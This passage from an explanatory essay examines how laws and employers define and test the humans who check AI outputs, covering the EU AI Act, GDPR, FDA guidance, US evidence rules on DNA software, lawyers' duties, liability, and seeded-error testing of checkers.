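The change may be modest in practice. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, written before the amendment, confirmed that even under the old version organisations had no obligation to measure employees' knowledge. Deployers of high-risk systems must still choose competent overseers under Article 26, but Article 4 doesn't specify how much AI literacy those overseers need.

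The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

Suppose each of the two checkers wrongly confirms half of the false matches and wrongly rejects 3% of the true ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 25% of the false matches, and at least one will reject about 6% of the true ones. But if the same lookalikes fool both, they will still confirm half of the false matches.

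This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where two checks are considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those settings can do serious harm, such as a wrongful arrest.

Organisations still have some time to work out what the Act requires. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. One reason was a delay in preparing technical standards, which are meant to give providers practical ways to comply.

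The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) say that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). A company therefore can't avoid that classification by having an employee approve each output. The draft guidelines aren't binding, and they leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines.

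In the opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is. She writes that companies usually give the job to someone who already works for them, and that some senior staff who lost their jobs have returned as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. These people may know the work well, but a contractor who depends on the company for the next contract may not feel free to overrule its software.

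### When does human involvement count in data protection law?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, for example when the person explicitly consents. The article may not apply if a human takes a real part in the decision.

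In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection regulators said that organisations can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators didn't explain how a reviewer would prove that competence.

In a 2023 case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud, Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, and noted that Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. An organisation that relies on human review may therefore have to produce evidence about its reviewers in court, even though no rule specifies beforehand what evidence would be enough.

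Later that year, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A bank employee's signature on the refusal doesn't necessarily change that.

After this ruling, a bank might want to show that its employees often depart from the score. That would be some evidence of independence but not of accuracy.

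The UK has put a similar test into legislation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act sets no qualifications for the human.

### The US exemption for medical software

Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, some software that advises health care professionals is not regulated as a medical device. Among other conditions, the developer must intend professionals to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify for this exemption, so software that marks head scans for bleeding is a medical device regardless of the radiologist's skill.

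The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. To address checkers' lack of information, it recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations and what data they used to build and test it. It also treats software for urgent decisions as a device, because a professional may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

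But the exemption identifies the checker by profession and doesn't require any test of ability. A newly qualified doctor and a leading specialist both count as health care professionals, regardless of which errors each would catch. The physicians in the Qazi trial had time and reference works to check the advice, but they still got many of the cases with planted errors wrong.

Software that meets all the conditions doesn't need FDA review as a device. The law therefore relies on a professional having the opportunity to check each recommendation, instead of a regulator examining the program, and it requires no evidence that the professional is able to check them.

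### Who can vouch for software in court?

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets a more detailed test. A witness can qualify as an expert through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", which covers several of the standards a hospital might use to choose its checkers. The judge must also find it more likely than not that the testimony is based on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court included a technique's known or potential error rate among the factors a judge can consider, but the rule doesn't require a record of how often the witness has been right.

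Programs that interpret DNA mixtures have led to disputes over which experts can vouch for them. When several people have touched an object, an analyst often can't separate their DNA profiles. Probabilistic genotyping software instead calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the laboratory's data would be if the mixture contained the suspect's DNA than if it contained an unknown person's in its place. The ratio depends on assumptions such as the number of contributors. The leading programs also use random sampling, so repeated runs can give slightly different ratios.

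In *People v. Hillary*, New York prosecutors charged Oral Hillary with strangling a 12-year-old boy in 2011. Analysts ran DNA data from a sample taken under the boy's fingernails through two programs. TrueAllele's result was inconclusive, but STRmix produced a likelihood ratio that pointed to Hillary. John Buckleton, who supported using STRmix in the case, was one of its creators and so among the people who knew it best.

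In 2016, the judge excluded the STRmix results because the state police laboratory that produced the data hadn't validated the program for its own procedures. Buckleton's knowledge of the program couldn't replace evidence of how it performed with that laboratory's data. The judge later acquitted Hillary after a trial without a jury.

*State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, involved a dispute over what an independent expert needs to see. The defence wanted to examine TrueAllele's source code. The program's developer, Mark Perlin, argued that published validation studies showed it worked, and that reading its 170,000 lines of code would take one person about eight and a half years. The appeal court ruled that the defence's experts should have access to the code, under an order to keep it confidential.

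The court treated software engineering, along with fields such as genetics and statistics, as relevant to whether TrueAllele was reliable. A geneticist might find a flaw in the program's model of DNA but miss a programming mistake, while a software engineer might do the opposite. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding error in STRmix had affected results in dozens of criminal cases.

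Perlin's argument still has some force, because reading code is a slow way to find out how often a program is wrong. Validation studies measure the error rate directly, but only for samples like the ones they test. A developer who runs these studies also has a financial interest in the result, which is one reason to want an outsider to check.

### AI evidence without an expert

Rule 702 applies when an expert witness relies on AI, but it is unclear whether it applies when AI output reaches a jury without such a witness. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in an abstract quoted by Solum (2026) in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police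 officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

The federal advisory committee on evidence rules published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment in August 2025. Under the proposal, machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if a human gave it would have to meet Rule 702's reliability standards, even when no expert presents it.

Some commenters thought AI evidence should never be admissible without an expert to explain it, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes a further concern that the cost of technical experts would put poorer litigants at a disadvantage. Critics also feared that the rule would encourage parties to replace human experts with AI. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the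 law professor Andrea Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this."

As a compromise, the committee's revised draft of May 2026 ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, but accepts other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. It also lists questions for the judge, such as whether the tests resembled the case and whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system.

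Under this draft, good evidence about a system could replace a person who vouches for it. Under the US medical software exemption, by contrast, a person's opportunity to review each recommendation replaces official scrutiny of the system. The draft is easier to defend because a study of errors at least measures something relevant to whether the output is right.

The committee hasn't recommended adopting even this version. At panels on 15 October 2026, experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says any such rule is more than three years away at the earliest. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

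Bellin would fill the gap with hearsay law, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit, because its usual remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

### What must a lawyer know about the tool?

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies its model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. The lawyer is clearly the checker, because lawyers remain responsible for their work whatever tools they use. They must have a reasonable understanding of the specific tool's capabilities and limitations, but they needn't become experts in AI. That understanding is closer to system knowledge than the general literacy in Article 4 of the AI Act is.

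How much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer using AI to summarize many long contracts may not have to read every contract. They can first read a smaller set, check the tool's summaries against it, and rely on the tool for the rest if those summaries are accurate.

The opinion doesn't specify how large that set should be. If a lawyer finds no errors in 20 randomly chosen summaries, the error rate across all the summaries could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 summaries without an error. The method also depends on the lawyer's ability to notice errors in the sample, which it doesn't test.

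Formal Opinion 512 is advisory, and each US state sets its own binding rules. Texas took a similar approach in a February 2025 ethics opinion, which, according to Baker Botts, applies the state's existing conduct rules to lawyers' use of generative AI.

Federal courts also rely on an older rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it. In October 2026, another advisory committee was due to consider adding a certification specifically about AI. According to Baker Botts, the committee's agenda materials recommended against this because courts already had the tools they needed. Rule 11 makes it easy to identify whom to punish for invented citations, but many still reach the courts, which shows that a signature doesn't ensure a check.

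### Who takes the blame for a missed error?

Naming a checker also gives people someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, responsibility falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

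After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The driver had been streaming television and clearly deserved some blame. But federal investigators also found that Uber hadn't designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crossings and had supervised its drivers poorly.

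Liability can also make checkers less willing to overrule an AI system. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people to imagine they were jurors in a case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. 50% sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% did when the AI had found it.

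A radiologist who expects that reaction has a reason to accept the AI's doubtful warnings. Some patients would benefit, because it would sometimes be right, but others would have unnecessary tests. Legal risk would then influence a decision that should depend on the scan.

Similar questions could arise under the AI Act. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely people followed the instructions that came with it. A detailed manual can help an overseer, but it can also help a provider argue that the overseer was at fault.

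Other laws put more responsibility on manufacturers. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets people injured by defective software claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence.

Some financial regulators would put more emphasis on the people in charge. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. UK banking rules already make named senior managers responsible for particular areas of their firms.

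Unlike a checker with two minutes per case, a senior manager can hire more checkers, give them more time or stop using a system. But the manager doesn't see individual outputs, so holding the manager accountable catches errors only if it leads them to find out whether the firm's checks work.

### Do oversight rules give false reassurance?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. As a result, he says, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because agencies and their suppliers can point to the human as a safeguard and avoid responsibility.

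Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to explain why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal. For instance, an agency couldn't defend a benefit-fraud score by promising that a caseworker would look at it unless there was evidence that caseworkers could correct the score.

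The experiments on wrong medical advice largely support Green's first claim, since even experienced doctors often missed half or more of the errors. But they don't show that every kind of checking fails. Someone who looks up each citation in a database can catch most invented ones. This is a reason to demand evidence for each task, as Green does, rather than assume that human oversight is always useless.

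His second claim is harder to test, because nobody knows which algorithms governments would have abandoned if they couldn't have promised oversight. The risk also depends on how a law is written. It is greatest where a human's presence removes other safeguards, as with the US medical software exemption, and smaller under the AI Act, which also makes providers of high-risk systems meet requirements such as accuracy and data quality. But a phrase like "human in the loop" could still make the public less worried than it should be.

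Defenders of open standards can reply that lawmakers have good reasons not to define competence in detail. The AI Act covers systems as different as job applicant rankers and asylum claim assessors, and no single qualification would suit everyone who oversees them. Article 14 therefore requires oversight measures to match a system's risks, autonomy and context. A detailed requirement could also go out of date long before legislators agreed to change it.

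Open standards let each sector set its own requirements, as some have done for other work. US rules require doctors who interpret mammograms to have read at least 960 in the previous two years. Airline pilots need a separate qualification for each type of airliner they fly and must pass regular simulator checks. A hospital regulator could similarly require radiologists to train on a particular AI system and retrain after a major update.

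This defence is much weaker in sectors where nobody sets such requirements. Recruitment has no equivalent of a medical licensing board or an aviation authority, so each employer decides who is competent to review an AI ranking of applicants. The first outsider to examine that decision may be a judge, after applicants have lost jobs they should have got.

Even a detailed requirement can measure the wrong thing. Reading 960 mammograms shows that a doctor has practice, but not how many cancers they found or how many wrong AI suggestions they would reject. The pilots' simulator check is a better model because it tests people on the emergencies they must handle. A regulator could require a comparable test for people who check AI.

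## How can one tell who is able to check?

A hospital that needs people to check its AI software can ask staff whether they feel able to do it, confirm that they hold the right licence, or test them on outputs with known errors. The first two take little effort. Testing takes preparation and staff time, but it is the only one of the three that measures how often staff catch errors and how often they override correct outputs.

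### Do people know when they can judge an AI answer?

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 15 short exchanges between a user and a medical chatbot to 115 people recruited online. The researchers classified ten of the chatbot's answers as accurate and five as inaccurate, but didn't ask a clinician to confirm this. About 95% of participants said they were at least somewhat confident they could understand health information on their own.

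Even so, the share of participants who rated an inaccurate answer as accurate ranged from 11%, for the advice to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous, to 36%, for the claim that a headache with disturbed vision was probably eye strain or dehydration.

Overall, participants disagreed with 58% of the inaccurate answers and 14% of the accurate ones. If disagreeing counts as an override, those are the catch rate and the false override rate. A third of the answers in the survey were wrong, so checking by these people would cut the error rate from 33% to 23%. If only 5% of the chatbot's answers were wrong, the same checking would raise the error rate to about 15%.

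Participants' ratings of their own health literacy were not significantly related to how much they trusted the chatbot. This result doesn't show whether people can assess their own ability, because someone who is good at telling right answers from wrong ones will trust the right ones more and the wrong ones less, and so may have the same average trust as anyone else. A test of self-assessment would compare people's self-ratings with how well they distinguished accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

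A trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared people's beliefs with a measurement, but it measured their speed, not their ability to check AI output. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

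| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The programmers knew their projects well and had worked both with and without AI, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong. One likely reason is that nobody did the same task both ways, so they had no direct comparison. Checkers have a similar problem. They don't see the errors they miss, so a checker who remembers catching ten can't tell whether there were twelve or forty.

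AI tools have improved since that trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025. When they could use AI, ten programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out zero effect.

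These estimates probably understate the benefit, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. METR thinks AI probably speeds up programmers now, but that doesn't mean the original participants were right about their own work in early 2025.

In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had made them three times as fast. The median estimate of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

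METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests this is because the staff knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured. If so, showing checkers their own test results could help them judge their abilities better.

People may be better at judging how reliable they are on a particular case than at judging their general ability. In the breast biopsy study, for example, the pathologists' doubts were a useful guide to which readings needed a second look.

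### What can a chatbot or its provider confirm about a user?

A chatbot generates its reply from the text it receives, which includes the conversation, instructions from the company that runs the service, and sometimes notes saved from earlier chats. If a user writes that they are a cardiologist, the chatbot can compare the claim with the rest of the text but can't look at a diploma. Technical vocabulary is weak evidence of expertise, since patients with a long illness often learn it, and anyone can have another chatbot write the question.

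False claims of expertise can outnumber true ones even when few people lie. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users are doctors who all say so, and 2% of the other users falsely claim to be doctors. Among 100,000 users, 1,000 claims would be true and 1,980 false. A provider that allows franker or more technical answers for anyone who claims to be a doctor, on the assumption that a doctor will check them, would be wrong in roughly two-thirds of these cases.

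Some services check users' professional status. OpenEvidence, an AI service for medical questions, uses the National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number that the US government issues to health care providers. But anyone can look up these numbers in a public register, so entering one doesn't prove that it belongs to the user. A service can get stronger evidence by comparing a photo ID with the register or by requiring a login issued by the user's employer.

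Even perfect confirmation of a licence doesn't prove that its holder can judge a particular answer. US medical licences aren't limited to one specialty, so a psychiatrist who asks about a chest scan passes the same check as a radiologist. A check at sign-up also can't show that the licence holder will read each answer carefully or won't share the account.

Companies that train AI models have more control over their checkers, because they choose and pay them, but they face a similar problem. OpenAI relies on contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 404 Media, September 2026) reports that several contractors lost this work because they used AI to do it. One contractor said that in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught."

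That is an anonymous estimate, and nobody has published a count. But Cox also obtained internal documents that forbid contractors to use AI. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors he interviewed, said it hires its experts for their "expertise and judgement" and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Confirming people's expertise at hiring doesn't ensure that their later ratings come from their own judgment.

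Other contractors review the ratings for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, too many dashes or very quick work. Reviewers who rely on these signs will miss people who disguise their use of AI, and may suspect honest people who work fast. They also can't identify someone who just doesn't care. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox about either choosing between answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

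The company would quickly expose a contractor who chooses at random if it included some comparisons where the better answer is already known, since random choices between two answers are wrong about half the time. This check works less well on a contractor who consults a capable AI model, because the model may well pick the better answer. To catch that contractor, the company would need comparisons that the model gets wrong.

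### How do seeded errors work?

Airports have tested their baggage screeners with seeded errors for decades. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener doesn't know which bags the machine will alter and must press a button when they see a threat. The machine then shows them whether they found or missed an artificial threat, and it also records any alarm they raise on a bag without one.

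This method tests people during ordinary work, when they are tired or bored, rather than in an exam. It also gives them quick, clear feedback, which Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for learning and which people who check AI output rarely get.

With AI, researchers have used seeded errors mostly to study groups of people, as in the experiments that gave radiologists wrong suggestions, or to study new tools. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors insert subtle mistakes into code that ChatGPT had written. A model trained to criticise code then caught more of these mistakes than paid human reviewers did.

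An employer could use the same method to choose checkers. A law firm might take AI-drafted contracts that it has already verified, change a payment date in one and delete an exception in another, then mix them into its lawyers' usual work. To keep the test from harming a client, the firm's software would have to restore the correct text afterwards, even when the lawyer approves the altered version.

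### How many errors does a test need?

A checker who catches 15 of 20 planted errors has an observed catch rate of 75%, but luck plays a large part in such a short test. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. A colleague who catches 11 of 20 has an interval from about 34% to 74%, so the test gives only weak evidence that the first checker is better.

In the first section's example, where 5% of outputs are wrong and the checker spoils 3% of the right ones, checking reduces errors only if the checker catches more than 57% of the wrong ones. A score of 15 out of 20 makes that likely but doesn't establish it.

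| Errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Outputs that contain this many errors if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 53% to 89% | 1,000 |
| 75 of 100 | 66% to 82% | 5,000 |
| 300 of 400 | 71% to 79% | 20,000 |

The last column shows why waiting for real errors is slow. A checker who reviews 50 outputs a day would need 20 working days to see 1,000, and someone would then have to examine all of them to find the 20 or so errors. If the employer plants an error in one of every ten outputs, the checker sees 20 errors in four days, and the employer already knows where they are.

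In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger recommend combining enough results before judging an individual airport screener. A small hospital might never collect enough to rank its radiologists, but it could still pool their results to find out whether its checks work overall.

### Why the test must include correct outputs

A checker who rejects everything catches 20 of 20 seeded errors, so the test must also count how many correct outputs the checker rejects. This requires including outputs that the employer knows are right.

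Suppose the checker who caught 15 errors is also tested on 180 correct outputs and wrongly rejects six. The false override rate is 3.3%, with a 95% interval from about 1.5% to 7.1%. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time in normal use, these scores imply that checking would reduce errors from 50 to about 44 per 1,000 outputs. But the number after checking would be about 20 if the true catch rate and false override rate were both at the favourable ends of their intervals, and about 91 if both were at the unfavourable ends.

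Most of that uncertainty comes from the false override rate, because correct outputs greatly outnumber wrong ones in normal use. Adding correct outputs to the test may therefore help more than adding errors. This is relatively easy when the employer has a large archive of verified work.

### Why record a judgment before showing the AI's answer?

A test can reveal more if checkers write down their own answers before they see the AI's. Suppose two radiologists each review 20 scans that the software got wrong, and each gives the right diagnosis on 12. One had 13 right before seeing the software's answers and then abandoned one of them. The other had 19 right and abandoned seven. Their catch rates are the same, but the first needs more practice at reading scans, while the second reads them very well and gives in to the software too easily.

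Recording an initial judgment also lets everyday work serve as evidence. When later results show who was right, a hospital can count how often each radiologist switched from a right answer to a wrong one and how often they did the reverse.

It is less clear that judging first makes people better checkers. Sánchez favours a pattern in which clinicians form their own hypotheses first, treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence and verify any disagreement. But he presents this as a concept that nobody has shown to improve patients' outcomes.

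*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of judging before seeing the AI's answer, with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first could therefore help people catch more of the AI's errors but also lead them to reject more of its correct answers. It didn't take the radiologists longer, contrary to a common objection.

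The method suits scans and yes-or-no decisions better than long documents. A lawyer who wrote a whole contract before reading the AI's draft would lose the time the AI was meant to save. But the lawyer could first list the five or six terms the contract must contain, then compare the draft with that list.

### Do seeded errors resemble real ones?

People who test checkers by planting errors tend to plant ones that come easily to mind. They might change a number or swap left for right, even though the AI system typically fails by leaving out something important. A checker could then do well on the test by looking for suspicious numbers and still miss most real errors.

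An employer can reduce this problem by testing checkers on the system's past mistakes. But these will only include mistakes that someone noticed, so the test will probably be easier than the real work. The employer also needs to update the test whenever the system changes, and checkers may start to recognise errors they have seen before.

Planting many errors can also change how people check. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test that plants errors in a tenth of outputs may therefore overstate the share of errors people catch in normal use, though the planted errors could also keep people alert enough to notice the real ones.

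An old method from software engineering shows how much it matters that seeded errors resemble real ones. Suppose reviewers find 15 of 20 seeded errors in a document, along with 30 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones, the reviewers have found 75% of them, so the document contained about 40 real errors and about 10 remain. If real errors are harder to find and the reviewers caught only half of them, the document contained 60 and 30 remain.

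The best way to find out is to compare the two catch rates. An employer could have several people thoroughly examine a random sample of the outputs that checkers approved, then estimate how many real errors got through. This is expensive, but the employer only needs to do it often enough to know whether the cheaper test can be trusted.

### Who supplies the answer key?

Someone has to decide which outputs in a test are right, and even answer keys written by experts contain errors. Seeding avoids part of this problem. If a verified report gives a dose of 5 milligrams and the employer changes it to 50, the employer knows the new dose is wrong. But the employer still needs to know that the original report was right, and measuring the false override rate requires knowing the same about every unaltered output. When the output is a judgment, such as whether a contract term is fair, a test can only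 show whether the checker agrees with whoever wrote the key.

Some tasks largely avoid this problem because the answer becomes known later. Code passes or fails its tests, a forecast comes true or doesn't, and surgeons may find the tumour a radiologist suspected. A hospital can then score a checker on decisions made months ago, without asking a panel who was right.

In breast screening, for example, some cancers appear between one screening and the next, and some of these "interval cancers" were visible on the earlier mammogram. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women described by Sánchez, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women when AI supported the radiologists and 1.76 with standard reading by two radiologists. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

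Interval cancers are much less useful for scoring an individual. At the trial's rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would have about eight cases a year, and some of those cancers would have been invisible or absent at screening.

In other areas of medicine, only some patients get a definite answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) discusses this problem, known as partial verification, for lumps in the thyroid gland. Examining tissue after surgery can settle what a lump was, but patients whose lumps look harmless usually don't have surgery. A checker is therefore more likely to find out about wrongly sending a patient to surgery than about wrongly reassuring one. Scores based only on confirmed cases would underrate overcautious checkers and overrate careless ones.

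Knowing the outcome may not settle whether a decision was good. Li and Wang point out that some thyroid cancers would never have caused harm. A doctor who diagnoses one is correct, but the patient might have been better off without the operation that followed.

### Why retest people who have already passed?

A checker's ability can decline, and using AI may be one cause. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI software to find polyps, which are growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after the software was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after.

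Each of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected experience to offer more protection. They also said detection rates fell more at centres where they had started higher. This may be because good doctors have more skill to lose, but unusually high rates also tend to fall by chance.

The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because other things may have changed at the same time, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). For example, doctors may have been busier and looked less carefully. The centres carried out 795 of the study's colonoscopies before the software arrived and 1,382 afterwards, counting those with AI.

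The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in about 25% of the colonoscopies they performed with AI, compared with 22.4% of those they performed without it in the same period and 28.4% before AI was introduced. If the software helps, the rate with AI should exceed the earlier rate, unless the patients or working conditions changed. A loss of skill could also explain some of the drop, if doctors who use AI search less carefully themselves.

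Sánchez treats the finding as a signal that needs further study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* also notes that there is little evidence on whether such software makes doctors better or worse over time. The possibility of a decline still justifies retesting, because an employer who tests people only before they start using AI would never notice it.

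Retesting individuals has the same sample-size problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 65%, an employer would need more than 300 seeded errors in each of the two tests. Few employers could give one person that many, but 20 checkers could each see about 16 in each test. The employer could then detect a decline across the team, but not tell which members had declined. The tests should also include some cases without AI, to find out whether people are losing their own skills or just paying less attention to the software's mistakes.

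### Where will future checkers come from?

Many of today's senior checkers learned by doing work that AI systems now do. Lawyers learned to recognise a bad contract by drafting and correcting hundreds of ordinary ones, and radiologists saw thousands of normal scans before they could trust themselves to notice a subtle abnormality. If junior staff only approve the software's output, they may never learn to spot its errors.

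In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automated factories depended on operators who had learned to run the process by hand, and that later generations of operators couldn't be expected to have the same skills.

Companies can delay the problem by rehiring people they have let go. McClune cites the research firm Gartner's prediction that 30% of employees replaced by AI will be rehired by 2029. But these people learned their jobs before AI took over part of the work, and they will eventually retire. If a specialist takes ten years to train, an employer that stops training juniors now may not notice the shortage until the mid-2030s.

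Training with AI doesn't have to produce weaker checkers. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of doctors who had trained with polyp-finding software and those who had trained conventionally. The doctors who had trained with the software did better on measures of quality. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result. Still, software that points out polyps a trainee has overlooked could plausibly teach the trainee where to look.

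Trainees probably learn much more if they commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. A junior radiologist who reads a scan, makes a diagnosis and then compares it with both the software's answer and a confirmed result gets practice and feedback. A junior who starts from the software's answer mostly gets practice at agreeing with it. Hospitals could set aside some cases for juniors to read first, and use seeded errors to teach them as well as to test them. This would take up some of the time the software saves.
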